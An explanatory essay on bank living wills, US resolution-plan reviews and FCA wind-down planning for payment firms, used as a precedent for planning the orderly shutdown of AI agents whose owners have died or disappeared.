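# Bank living wills and mandatory wind-down plans as a precedent for shutting down AI agents whose owner is gone

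## Why regulators ask firms to plan their own end

In banking, a living will is a plan for how a large bank could fail without wider damage, which the bank submits to its regulators while it is still healthy. Governments began to demand these plans after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when many felt they had to rescue large banks with public money. Regulators have since asked smaller institutions, including payment firms and small banks, for a simpler document called a wind-down plan, which describes how a firm would close in an orderly way, whether or not it had run out of money.

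AI agents raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or money, with little supervision. Its owner, the person or organisation it acts for, can die, dissolve or vanish while the agent is still running. For more than fifteen years, financial regulators have made firms write plans for their own closure, and that experience is relevant to whether people who deploy agents should write plans for shutting them down.

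### Why bankruptcy suits a bank badly

Most companies that cannot pay their debts go through a court procedure. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) describes the American version. The company files a petition, which stops creditors from collecting. Then either a trustee sells the assets and pays claims in an order set by law, or the company stays open and negotiates a plan to repay. This can take years. The delay is tolerable if the company makes furniture, because creditors can wait and customers can buy their chairs elsewhere.

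A bank's creditors include its depositors, who may need their money within days. In the half-century or so before the United States set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, unwinding a failed bank took about six years, and depositors got back only a fraction of their money. A slow bankruptcy procedure makes runs more likely, because depositors who expect delays and losses withdraw at the first hint of trouble. Since a bank has lent out most of its deposits, a run can bring down one that might have survived. Zhang adds that a sudden closure also harms the town, which loses the local loan officer's knowledge of which borrowers are reliable.

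Letting a bank fail can also disrupt payments. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock ran into trouble in 2007, and Geoffrey Wood's *Living Wills for Dying Banks* (ApertaContrada, 2009) asks why the authorities never considered the classic response of letting it fail and lending to other banks to stop the panic from spreading. An important part of his answer is that contracts would have stayed unsettled until the insolvency proceedings ended, and people and firms would have lost their banking services overnight. The government eventually nationalised the bank.

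Since 1933, the United States has kept failing banks out of the bankruptcy courts. The FDIC takes over a failing bank on a Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning, usually after selling it to another bank. More than 3,500 banks have failed since 1933, so the agency is experienced at this. Before 2010, though, its powers did not cover the wider financial groups that own banks, or investment banks such as Lehman Brothers.

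### What 2008 showed

Lehman filed for bankruptcy in the early hours of 15 September 2008. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2016) reports that it then controlled $700 billion in assets through more than 7,000 legal entities and had more than 900,000 derivatives positions (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). When Lehman's officials saw that failure was coming, they estimated that an orderly unwinding might take six months with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 14 September they learned that they would not get that support.

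The ordinary bankruptcy rules then made things worse. A bankruptcy filing normally stops creditors from cancelling contracts and seizing assets, but the law exempted Lehman's derivatives counterparties, and most of them rushed to cancel their contracts. Most of these contracts had no published prices, so each side calculated for itself what was owed. In one case Lehman claimed a counterparty owed it $484 million, while the counterparty claimed Lehman owed it $217 million. Meanwhile, a $62 billion money market fund that had lent to Lehman announced losses, and investors pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds within the week. On 16 September the Federal Reserve decided to rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan.

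Huertas and Lastra, in *Living Wills*, attribute much of the trouble to lack of preparation. Basic information about Lehman's structure and how its subsidiaries related to one another was missing, so nobody could act quickly or foresee how a step in one country would affect another. That is the best argument for a living will. Better records would have helped with the 7,000 entities, but Lehman would still have needed somebody to fund the six months, as its own estimate assumed.

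Governments paid for much of the rest. The US Congress authorised up to $700 billion for troubled institutions and markets, and the Treasury spent $443.5 billion of it. The Bank of England puts the British figure at £137 billion and says it was needed because there was no credible way to let banks fail. Zhang notes that most of the American institutions repaid their loans with interest. The public resented carrying the risk for firms that had kept their profits in better years.

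### From medicine to banking

The phrase "living will" comes from medicine. Kutner (1969) introduced it in *Due Process of Euthanasia* for a document stating which treatments a person would accept or refuse once they could no longer speak for themselves. The document can also name someone to decide for them, either by following the written instructions or by using their own judgement. Wood extended the comparison to companies, writing that an ordinary company already has a will of a sort, but that every company has the same one because bankruptcy law prescribes who gets paid and in what order. A bank's living will would be specific to that bank and would take effect while it was in trouble but had not yet failed.

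Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, usually gets the credit for bringing the term "living will" into finance. In a speech at the Mansion House in London on 17 June 2009, King (2009) proposed that every regulated bank produce a plan for its own orderly wind-down, which would give the authorities information they had lacked in the crisis. "Making a will should be as much a part of good housekeeping" for banks as for anyone else, he said, though he did not use the words "living will" in the speech. Zhang, who writes that King "supposedly" coined the term, finds members of the British Parliament using it three weeks later. Huertas and Lastra trace the idea back to a Treasury consultation paper of January 2008.

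The idea of living wills spread quickly. The leaders of the G20 countries called for them in September 2009, and the US Congress made them compulsory for the largest institutions in the Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010. Wood expected the plans to let authorities deal with a large failure without major damage to everyone else. He also expected managers who knew that their bank really could fail to run it more carefully. His commentator Alessandro Roselli doubted that the plans would matter so much, because he thought the main problem with international banks was getting supervisors in different countries to work together. Wood conceded that an orderly end would still not be easy, though living wills would help.

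### Recovery, resolution and wind-down

Recovery means the steps a bank takes to save itself. A bank with heavy losses might sell a subsidiary and issue new shares to stay open under its own management. Toronto Centre's *Recovery Planning* quotes the international standard, under which a recovery plan identifies options to restore a firm's strength when it is under severe stress. Huertas and Lastra want options that a bank can carry out within six months, and ideally within three.

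In resolution, a failing institution is dealt with by a public authority or under a special legal procedure. The bank has failed by then, and the aim is to keep its essential services going. In March 2009, the Bank of England used its new powers to deal with the Dunfermline Building Society, a small savings and mortgage lender. *Planning to fail* (Smith, 2026) lists the methods the Bank of England can use today. It can turn a large bank's debt into shares, so that investors bear the loss. It can transfer the business to a buyer, or to a temporary bank that it owns until a buyer appears. If a small bank's failure would cause little disruption to others, it can choose a modified insolvency that puts depositors first.

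Wind-down means ceasing business in an orderly way. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, and its *Wind-down Planning Guide* (2024) covers both firms that choose to leave a market and firms forced out by a crisis. A small bank might decide that deposit-taking no longer earns enough, repay its depositors or transfer their accounts to another bank, and then give up its licence. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, calls this a solvent exit. The PRA's *Solvent exit planning for non-systemic banks and building societies* tells small banks to prepare for a solvent exit even if it seems unlikely, but warns that one may not work when a bank fails quickly.

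The term "living will" means different things in different countries. Huertas and Lastra use it for the recovery plan and the resolution plan together, and they expect the authorities to write the resolution plan from data the bank supplies. In the United States it means only the resolution plan, which the bank writes. Congress also told these institutions to plan for failure under the ordinary Bankruptcy Code, with an FDIC takeover as the fallback. Zhang considers this a basic mistake because of the harm bankruptcy did to American banks and their towns before 1933.

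The FCA's *What is wind-down planning?* distinguishes planning for a firm's end from business continuity planning, in which a firm assumes it will carry on and works out how to keep going through a power cut or a flood. Much of the engineering around AI agents is continuity planning. For example, a program that restarts an agent after a crash will do so just as reliably when nobody is left who wants the agent to run.

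### Agents that outlast their owners

A long-running agent works for weeks or months, though not necessarily all the time. A scheduler may start it every few minutes, or an incoming email may start it. Each time, the agent reads its notes from last time, does whatever seems to need doing and stops until the next call. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that set the agent running for a purpose, makes a few arrangements at the start, none of which depends on the owner being alive. A provider supplies computing and draws on prepaid credit or charges a card, passwords and access keys are stored in a file, and some agents also have money to spend.

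Owner loss is the death, dissolution, lasting incapacity or disappearance of the owner while the agent still runs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) examines this problem for agents that live on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain and no single party can switch off. Such an agent can hold its own wallet of digital currency and pay its running costs from what it earns. When the owner dies or loses the keys, "nothing on the chain marks the transition", and the agent carries on trading. Nobody supervises it any more, so if its behaviour drifts from what the owner wanted, nobody notices or corrects it. If its wallet runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can restart it by paying money in.

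The paper is speculative design. It centres on an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. The self-funding agents are real, though. On Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, agents hold wallets, issue digital tokens to cover their costs and create successor agents. This is evidence that software can fund itself, but not that an agent has outlived its owner and done harm.

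An agent on an ordinary commercial service is easier to stop, because the provider can close the account and the payment card will eventually expire. Until then, the agent has little evidence of whether its owner has died, since an owner who is content with its work also sends no messages.

### A shop whose owner has died

Suppose a sole trader sells refurbished cameras online. Her AI agent writes the listings, answers customers, takes payment, orders spare parts and buys advertising. She repairs the cameras and posts the parcels. She has paid for the agent's computing until the end of the month, and it has access to the shop's website, email and payment account.

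A woman who sells cameras through an AI agent dies on a Tuesday. By Friday, eleven customers have paid for cameras that nobody will send. The agent answers the first complaints with a new delivery estimate, because parcels have been late before, and it keeps ordering parts on schedule. Her brother, who is dealing with the funeral, does not know the agent exists.

An emergency stop cuts off an agent at once to prevent harm, whatever it leaves unfinished. If the agent had begun sending customers' addresses to strangers, the right response would be to cancel all its access keys within minutes and sort out the orders later. A plain halt happens when nobody does anything. At the end of the month the computing credit runs out and the agent stops, with the customers' money still in the payment account, the supplier's invoice unpaid and every password still valid. If the brother then pays an overdue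 bill from the computing provider without knowing what it is for, the agent may start up again.

In an orderly wind-down, the shop first stops accepting orders. It then refunds customers and pays the supplier, as far as the funds allow, and cancels the subscriptions. The records and any remaining money go to the people handling the estate. Deprovisioning, the permanent removal of the agent's identity, credentials and access rights, comes last because the earlier steps need that access. The process requires somebody who knows that the owner has died, somebody or something to carry out the steps, and enough money to keep the agent or its replacement working in the meantime. The trader could have arranged all of this in an afternoon while she was alive, but her brother would have to start without being able to unlock her laptop.

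Before 1933, Zhang writes, American banks ceased all operations on the day they failed, with no period for winding down, and other people bore much of the cost. Regulators now make banks plan for failure while they are healthy, because a failing bank has neither the time nor the information to work out how to wind down. A camera shop with eleven unhappy customers does not threaten the financial system, and a duty that makes sense for a bank with thousands of subsidiaries may be absurd for a sole trader. But the trader won't be able to plan either once the plan is needed. Should deployers have to plan an agent's ending in advance, as banks must plan theirs?

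## What a bank's living will contains and how it is judged

Large banks have filed living wills with American regulators since July 2012. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve, which supervises the groups that own banks, review the plans together. The agencies rejected many of the early plans, but in May 2026 they reported finding nothing formally wrong with any of the 64 they had just reviewed. How reassuring that is depends on what the banks have to write and what the agencies check.

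### Who has to file, and how often

Congress created the duty in section 165(d) of the Dodd–Frank Act, which is now in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*. It applies to large bank holding companies, which own a bank and often other businesses, such as a securities dealer. Congress first set the threshold at $50 billion in total assets and raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The law also covers other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises, but there are none at present. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, pointed this out in a speech published in January by his office, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks.

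Foreign banks with American operations count their worldwide assets towards the $250 billion filing threshold, so even a large bank with a modest office in New York has to file, which is why foreign filers far outnumber American ones.

The two agencies set the timetable in a joint rule, *Resolution Plans* (2019), published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The eight largest and most complex American banks file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a shorter "targeted" one that covers capital, cash and any topics the agencies have picked at least a year ahead. A middle group, which includes American Express, also alternates but files every three years. The remaining filers, in practice foreign banks with smaller American operations, file a reduced plan every three years, describing only what has changed.

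Companies used to file more often, because the first version of the rule, in 2011, required annual filings. By 2016 regulators were telling GAO, Congress's auditor, that reviewing the plans cost them money, and companies complained that their own costs had gone up too.

A bank can change a lot during a three-year gap between filings, so banks have 45 days to notify the agencies of a large merger or a fundamental change of strategy. The agencies can also demand an update between filings. After Capital One bought the card company Discover, it submitted an interim update, and the Federal Reserve (2025) released a summary of it. Capital One's next full plan was due by July 2026.

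### What goes into a plan

The bank first works out which of its activities other people depend on. The joint rule in the eCFR defines a critical operation as one whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States, and a core business line as one whose loss would cost the bank itself a lot of revenue, profit or value. If a bank settles payments for hundreds of smaller banks and also has a profitable credit card business, the payment service is a critical operation and the cards are a core business line. Losing the card business would hurt shareholders, but customers could get cards elsewhere. The agencies review the banks' operations at least every six years and can add critical operations that a bank left out.

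Next the bank lists its material entities, which are the subsidiaries and foreign offices that matter to those activities or to the resolution. It then maps each activity to the entities that perform it, a map nobody had for Lehman.

The central part of a full plan is the strategic analysis, in which the bank describes what it would do, how long each step would take, and how much capital and cash each material entity would need in normal times and in failure. The bank must also list the plan's weaknesses, with a timeline for fixing them. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Section 165(d) Resolution Plan Submissions by Domestic Covered Companies* also asks the largest banks to estimate how much cash each subsidiary would use up between the parent's bankruptcy filing and the time when other lenders would deal with the subsidiary again.

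The bank must not count on a government rescue, and it has to allow for failing in a severe recession. A foreign bank must not assume that its home government's actions will spare its American subsidiaries.

A good deal of the plan covers shared services. The computers, buildings and support staff that one company in a banking group uses often belong to another. If the company that owns the data centre goes bankrupt, a solvent sister company may lose its systems. The plan therefore lists shared staff and facilities, the service agreements between entities, and the legal owner and licences of each important piece of software. Several large banks have moved shared services into separate subsidiaries with their own money, so the services can continue while the rest of the group is broken up.

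The bank describes how it books and hedges its derivatives trades and which counterparties matter most. The largest banks also plan how they would shrink the derivatives portfolio after a failure by selling contracts, cancelling them or letting them expire, and estimate the cost. Regulators have found more fault with this part than with any other in recent years.

The board of directors approves the plan before the bank files it, and a senior manager is responsible for keeping it up to date. The largest banks also set triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that start the plan when they occur. For example, if the parent's spare cash falls to the amount its subsidiaries would need in a failure, the board has to meet and decide whether to send them the cash and prepare a bankruptcy filing. Triggers guard against delay, because managers of a troubled bank tend to hope that next week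 will be better, and each week they wait uses up cash the plan needs.

Every plan has a public section and a confidential one. The public section names the main entities and officers, gives summary figures and describes the strategy in general terms, including the types of potential buyers. In American Express' *Resolution Plan* (2025), the public section is 27 pages long and describes a preferred strategy and some alternatives, none of which relies on extraordinary government support. Outsiders cannot tell from such a summary whether the cash estimates are sensible, so they have to rely on the agencies' judgment.

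Congress did not require the executor, meaning the person, body or system that carries out a plan once it is triggered, to follow a bank's living will. For a bank holding company, the executor would be the managers or a trustee working under a bankruptcy court, or the FDIC if the government used its fallback powers. A living will is therefore more like a briefing than a will, and most of its value lies in the records, contracts and money that the bank puts in place while preparing it. An AI agent's plan would probably have to specify more of the shutdown in advance, because no experienced agency is standing by to improvise when, for example, the owner of a camera shop dies.

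### Letting only the parent fail

Most large banking groups have a parent company that does little business of its own. It sells shares and bonds to investors and passes the money to the subsidiaries that take deposits and trade. In a single-point-of-entry strategy, only this parent goes bankrupt. Its investors take the losses while the subsidiaries stay open. All eight of the largest American banks plan to use this strategy if they fail. Other banks can choose a different one. The law firm Davis Polk notes in *Triennial full filers* that the agencies prescribe no strategy for the middle group.

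In a hypothetical group with a single bank, the bank has assets of $100 billion. It owes its depositors $80 billion and its parent $10 billion, which leaves equity (assets minus debts) of $10 billion. The parent's assets are its shares in the bank, worth $10 billion, and its $10 billion loan to the bank. It owes bondholders $12 billion, so its own equity is $8 billion. The bank then loses $12 billion on bad loans.

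| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the parent cancels its loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank** | | | |
| Assets | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Owed to depositors | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Owed to parent | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Equity | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| **Parent** | | | |
| Value of shares in the bank | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Value of loan to the bank | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Owed to bondholders | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Equity | 8 | −4 | −4 |

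After the loss the bank has assets of 88 and debts of 90, so it is insolvent. The parent cancels the 10 that the bank owes it. The bank now owes money only to its depositors and has equity of 8, so it can open the next morning. The parent is left with a bank worth 8 and debts of 12, and files for bankruptcy. The bank's shares go to a new, debt-free holding company, which a trustee runs for the benefit of the old parent's creditors. The parent's shareholders lose all 8 of their equity, and its bondholders get back 8 of their 12. Together they absorb the whole loss of 12, and the depositors lose nothing.

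Cancelling the loan creates no new money, and the parent's equity is −4 both before and after. It only changes which company is insolvent. A court can deal with the parent slowly because the parent has bondholders and no depositors.

The parent has to support its subsidiaries before it files for bankruptcy. If it filed first, its bondholders could object to its giving away a loan that was worth 8 to them. Large banks therefore sign a secured support agreement in advance, which commits the parent to providing this support and gives the subsidiaries a claim on its assets if it doesn't. Derivatives are another danger, because many contracts used to let a counterparty cancel when its trading partner's parent failed, even if the partner was still paying. In 2017 regulators adopted rules that require the largest banks to write limits on this right into their contracts.

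The parent also needs enough bondholders to absorb the loss, so the Federal Reserve requires the largest groups to keep a minimum amount of long-term debt. In the example, the parent had put 20 into the bank. If the bank lost 22, it would be 2 short of what it owed its depositors, and rearranging the group would not close that gap. Even a smaller loss could make the plan fail if depositors panicked. The rescued bank has equity of 8, but it would need 30 in cash if customers asked to withdraw that much on Monday morning.

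### The credibility test and the sanctions

The two agencies have to decide whether a plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly resolution under the Bankruptcy Code. Neither Congress nor the agencies have defined "credible". The closest definition in the joint rule is of "rapid and orderly resolution", which means reorganising or liquidating the bank within a reasonable period and in a way that substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to American financial stability. The agencies can question the bank's staff and ask for more information while they decide.

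Under the joint rule in the eCFR, a deficiency is a weakness that could undermine the plan's feasibility, while a shortcoming is a lesser weakness that raises questions about feasibility. Suppose a bank plans to sell its securities dealer within ninety days of failing. If the law barred every plausible buyer, that would probably be a deficiency. If there were buyers, but the bank had not checked how long foreign regulators would take to approve the sale, a shortcoming seems more likely.

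The line between a shortcoming and a deficiency is a matter of judgement, and both agencies must agree before calling something a deficiency. A bank with a shortcoming has until its next plan to explain or fix it, and otherwise risks having it declared a deficiency.

A bank with a deficiency normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan, which may have to include changes to its business. If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies can impose stricter capital, borrowing or cash requirements, or restrict the bank's growth and activities. If two more years pass without an adequate plan, they can order the bank to sell parts of itself, after consulting the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main American financial regulators. The agencies can also take a year to review the original plan, so more than three years could pass between a bad plan and a forced sale. They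 have never ordered such a sale. Depositors and investors cannot sue to speed up the process, because Congress ruled out private lawsuits based on a plan.

### How the agencies have graded the plans

The agencies responded to the first plans, from 2012, with further instructions and gave no formal grades. In August 2014, they criticized the next round of plans, from 11 large American and foreign firms. They said the firms had made unrealistic assumptions about how customers and counterparties would behave, and had not made the structural changes needed for an orderly failure. The Congressional Research Service paper *"Living Wills": The Legal Regime for Constructing Resolution Plans* reports that all 11 firms fell short of the minimum requirements, although some of the plans ran to tens of thousands of pages. Only the FDIC formally declared the plans not credible. The Federal Reserve told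 the firms to improve but did not join in that finding, so the agencies could not impose sanctions.

In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected living wills for the first time, finding the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo not credible. They disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Citigroup was the only one of the eight largest American banks whose plan neither agency rejected.

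Four of the five rejected banks had fixed their plans by the end of the year. Wells Fargo had not, and in December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it revised its plan again. This is the only time they have used these sanctions. The case suggests that a modest penalty can work quickly on a bank that wants to expand, but a single case is weak evidence.

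Later reviews of the eight largest banks found shortcomings, but the agencies did not jointly find a deficiency. In June 2024 they identified weaknesses in the 2023 plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. All four concerned how the bank would unwind its derivatives. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve did not, so the weakness counted as a shortcoming.

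In May 2026, the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the July 2025 plans of the eight largest domestic banks and 56 foreign ones (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking*, 2026). They also concluded that the four banks had dealt with their derivatives weaknesses.

There is some evidence of real improvement behind this. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the largest banks had run exercises in speeding up asset sales, delaying payments that could wait and drawing on backup sources of cash. They had also put considerable work into finding legal obstacles abroad. But the agencies were also changing how they supervised. They were short of staff, under political pressure to regulate more lightly, and more willing to rely on banks' internal checks. When they decided that the derivatives problems were fixed,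 they cited confirmation from the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors.

At least some of the eight had received a shortcoming in every earlier round, so their sudden perfect results may partly reflect more lenient grading. The agencies gave most of these banks only two general areas to work on for their next full plans, due in 2027. They also said they would run more tests of what the banks can actually do, which should provide better evidence than another set of documents.

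On 29 September 2026, the agencies published a second batch of letters, on the plans that five domestic and ten foreign organisations had filed in October 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies found no formal deficiencies in any of the 15 plans, but doubted whether American Express's was feasible. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists a separate letter to American Express and a template letter for firms in the middle group.

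The American Express letter shows that regulators can criticize a bank's plan without giving it either formal grade. Gould, who votes as a member of the FDIC's board, opposed sending the letter. According to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026), he objected that the agencies wanted the company to address significant concerns without specifying them or explaining what would happen if it failed to. He described the comments as falling below a "shortcoming". They still matter because the agencies can be stricter about the company's next plan.

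### The FDIC's separate rule for insured banks

Section 165(d) plans cover the holding company, which would go through bankruptcy. The FDIC would take over a failed insured bank itself, and it has a separate planning rule for insured banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The FDIC bases the rule on its general powers, and Gould argues in his OCC speech that no statute explicitly authorises it.

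Banks with $100 billion or more send the FDIC full resolution plans. Those with between $50 billion and $100 billion send less demanding "informational filings", and the FDIC (2025) released the public sections of six of these in November 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*, the rule covers 48 banks. Nine belong to the largest American groups and file every two years, and the rest file every three. In 2026 the FDIC proposed exempting the 16 banks with less than $100 billion and having the others file every three years.

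A group can therefore owe two plans for two kinds of failure. American Express filed its holding company's plan in October 2025, and the FDIC's schedule gave its bank until July 2026 to submit another. The bank's plan has to help the FDIC keep the bank running and find a buyer, perhaps within days. The agency therefore wants large banks to be able to set up a virtual data room quickly, which is a secure online store of a bank's records that bidders and the FDIC can inspect when the bank fails.

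The FDIC also needs to know which resources the bank cannot run without. The rule's text in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Redline current regulation 360.10 and resolution planning rule text* includes systems, data, key staff, intellectual property and buildings among the resources that support critical services. Outsourced resources count too, so a bank must list a data centre that supports these services even if another company owns it.

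### Who writes the plan in Europe and Britain

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the authority writes the resolution plan and the bank has to show that it can be carried out, as Huertas and Lastra expected. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, plans for the largest banks in the euro area. The banks supply the data, and if the board finds a serious obstacle to its plan, it can make a bank change its structure or operations. The Bank of England chooses the strategy for each British bank. The major banks then assess whether they have enough resources to absorb losses, and whether they could keep operating, coordinate and communicate during a resolution. They publish summaries of these assessments, and the Bank of England publishes its own view, as it did in 2022 and 2024. The authority that writes the plan would also have to act on it, whereas in the United States a bankruptcy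 judge who neither wrote nor assessed the plan may end up in charge.

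## Wind-down plans at payment firms and small banks

Payment firms move money for their customers or hold it as electronic money, a balance that people can spend through an app or a card. When one of these firms fails, the financial system normally carries on, but a customer whose wages are in the app may have no money for food. Britain's compensation scheme for bank deposits does not pay out when the payment firm itself fails. The FCA's *Changes to the safeguarding regime for payments and e-money firms* (2025) reports that 12% of British consumers used an account with a payment firm in 2024, up from 1% in 2017. E-money firms alone held about £26 billion for their customers.

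There are far too many small financial firms for regulators to review each one's plan as they do for the largest banks. The FCA supervises the finances of 49,000 firms, according to *Our framework* (2020). It accepts that some will fail and tries to make the failures orderly. When a failure is disorderly, other firms pay through the compensation scheme, which charges its costs to the rest of the industry. Between 2013 and 2017 the scheme paid out £846 million over firms that only the FCA regulates.

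### What a wind-down plan contains

A firm that follows the FCA's Wind-down Planning Guide begins by identifying the events that could end it, such as the loss of its biggest client, a long recession or the breakdown of a computer system it cannot replace. It finds them by reverse stress testing, which starts from the firm's failure and works back to the events that could cause it, instead of starting from a shock and working out the damage, as an ordinary stress test does.

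The FCA points out that a firm can stop being viable well before its money runs out, for example because clients lose confidence and leave. Suppose a money-transfer firm needs at least 70% of its current revenue to cover its costs, and a single supermarket chain brings in 40%. Losing the chain would leave the firm with 60%, which could force it to close even if it had plenty of cash. Managers who had only tested a 10% fall in revenue would have missed this risk.

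The wind-down runs from the board's formal decision to close until the FCA cancels the firm's licence. The plan lists the steps, how long each will take and preferably who is responsible. The firm stops taking new clients, settles unfinished transactions, returns customers' money, deals with complaints, ends its contracts and gives up its offices. Before cancelling the licence, the FCA checks whether the firm has unresolved complaints or still holds client money. In the FCA's experience, three months may not be enough, and at least nine is usually more realistic.

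The firm also needs people and systems that will stay until the end. Employees tend to look for new jobs once they hear the firm is closing, so the plan should include bonuses for essential staff. Suppliers and landlords may demand immediate payment, and clients who owe money may stop paying. If another company runs the firm's computers, the contract has to allow for a wind-down. The FCA also warns that some of the people who wrote the plan may have left by the time it is needed.

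The plan has a separate section on communication, because a leak could start a rush of withdrawals. The firm decides in advance who will speak to customers, staff, suppliers and regulators, and in what order. It can also draft the announcements and prepare a web page and a telephone line before a crisis.

For payment firms, a plan must also show how the firm would quickly identify and return each customer's money. The FCA's guide to licensing these firms adds duties that a general plan might miss. The firm has to allow time for shops that take payments through it to find another provider. It also has to keep its defences against hackers working during the closure, and it needs a separate trigger for taking advice on insolvency in case the orderly closure goes wrong.

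### When to start

The trigger for a wind-down should be a number that somebody checks regularly, because a statement such as "We will consider closing if conditions become very difficult" is too vague to check. When the firm crosses the threshold, the board has to consider whether to wind down, but the firm does not close automatically. The FCA's *Observations on wind-down planning* (2022) argues that a number puts the onus on the directors to show that the firm can continue. An AI agent whose owner has died has no board, so a trigger that only requires a board decision would not stop it.

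To set the number, a firm has to work out what closing will cost. For example, a payment firm might expect to need nine months to close. It would spend £200,000 a month on running costs and another £450,000 in total on redundancy payments, lawyers and cancelled contracts. Existing customers would still bring in £300,000 in fees.

| £ million | Nine months, as planned | Twelve months, after a delay |
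|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| One-off costs | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Remaining revenue | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| **Cash needed** | **1.95** | **2.55** |

The board sets its trigger at £2 million of cash, which looks slightly cautious. Tracing all the customers then takes three months longer than planned. Staff, computers and offices cost a further £600,000, so the firm needs £2.55 million. It started the wind-down too late, with only £2 million, and runs out of money about a week into the tenth month, with some customers still untraced.

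Even without a delay, £2 million might not be enough. If the one-off costs come early and the £300,000 arrives only in the last month, the firm will have paid out £2.05 million by the end of the eighth month. The firm can also lose cash before the wind-down begins. If it is losing £150,000 a month and the board spends two months looking for a buyer after the trigger is reached, it starts the wind-down with £1.7 million. To allow for both the search and the three-month delay, the trigger would have to be £2.85 million.

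The FCA gives a larger hypothetical example of the timing problem, in which a firm's cash falls from £75 million after the first day to £4 million in the fourth month, then recovers to £36 million after the firm sells assets. A board that looked only at the final balance would not see how close the firm came to running out of cash. Firms with good forecasts generally projected their cash daily for the first two weeks, weekly until the end of the third month and monthly after that.

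Some firms keep a wind-down reserve in a separate account and let nobody spend it without the board's approval. The account must not be at a bank that could seize it. A bank that has lent the firm money may have a right to take the deposit to cover the loan, so the reserve could be gone when the firm needs it.

A high trigger also has drawbacks, because it ties up reserve money that could pay for new products and may close a firm that would have recovered. The FCA's illustration therefore has amber and red warning levels above the wind-down trigger. The firm cuts ordinary costs as losses begin and tries more drastic rescue measures later, while it still has enough money to close properly.

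### What the FCA found in firms' plans

The FCA's 2022 review covered some of the largest firms in several markets, including some outside payments. The pandemic had made the FCA worry about whether firms could pay for their own closure. Its staff read the firms' wind-down plans and questioned the firms about their cash forecasts and dependence on parent companies. They found most plans were at an early stage and many had substantial gaps.

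Many firms assumed they would start a wind-down with about as much cash as they usually held, although a shortage of cash might be the reason for closing. Instead of forecasting their costs in detail, some used a standard regulatory figure based on fixed overheads, which could be too high or too low. Others had no numerical trigger for starting a wind-down, or had chosen one without considering what a wind-down would cost.

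Many plans also said that an orderly closure would depend on help from the rest of the group. If the parent owns the computers, employs the staff and holds the supplier contracts, its failure could leave the British firm with money but no means of using it. Some firms proposed to transfer the contracts to themselves once the parent was in trouble. The FCA did not find this credible, because such transfers take a lot of time and work. It advised firms to consider what they could do while business was normal.

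For its 2025 review, the FCA picked 14 payment and e-money firms with different business models. It asked them for information, held meetings at their offices and gave each firm its own feedback. None fully met the FCA's expectations.

Firms had tried to structure their plans correctly, but the content was often incomplete. Almost all the plans had little connection to the firm's day-to-day risk management. Some lacked the detail needed to carry them out, or assumed that nothing else would go wrong once the closure began. The FCA also criticised plans with no trigger for a shortage in customers' money or for a lapse in the insurance that protected it. Firms had not always considered what could delay a closure, such as a duty to protect unclaimed balances for six years.

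The FCA had seen similar problems before. Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm that advises on these plans, mentions in *Payments firms* a January 2021 review in which no selected firm met the expected standards. It also describes an FCA check of 14 plans. Only one had triggers for an insolvent wind-down or considered when the firm would need outside advice. Eight gave no information about computer or cyber controls, which a firm needs to return customers' money. Some other firms had not started a plan.

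The sample was only fourteen firms, and the FCA judged their plans without seeing any of the firms close. A plan that misses some expectations can still be useful, and the FCA found good practice in parts of the plans, including regular run-throughs. Still, it repeatedly found weak triggers and poor cash forecasts over about four years, even though the industry knew the FCA was interested in these plans. Firms can copy a plan's headings from official guidance, but they have to work out for themselves how long it would take to find their customers and what that would cost.

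### Customers' money and the resolution pack

A payment firm must safeguard customers' money by keeping it apart from its own or insuring it. Many firms have done this badly. The FCA calculated that firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023 had safeguarded, on average, 65% less than they owed their customers. A wind-down plan cannot replace money that a firm failed to safeguard.

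The FCA introduced stricter safeguarding rules on 7 May 2026. Firms must now compare what they owe customers with what they have set aside at least once a day, except on weekends, public holidays and days when relevant foreign markets are closed. If a firm owes its customers £5 million but has only £4.9 million in the safeguarded account, it must add the missing £100,000, from its own money if necessary. Under the old rules, a careless firm might not have noticed such a gap until it failed.

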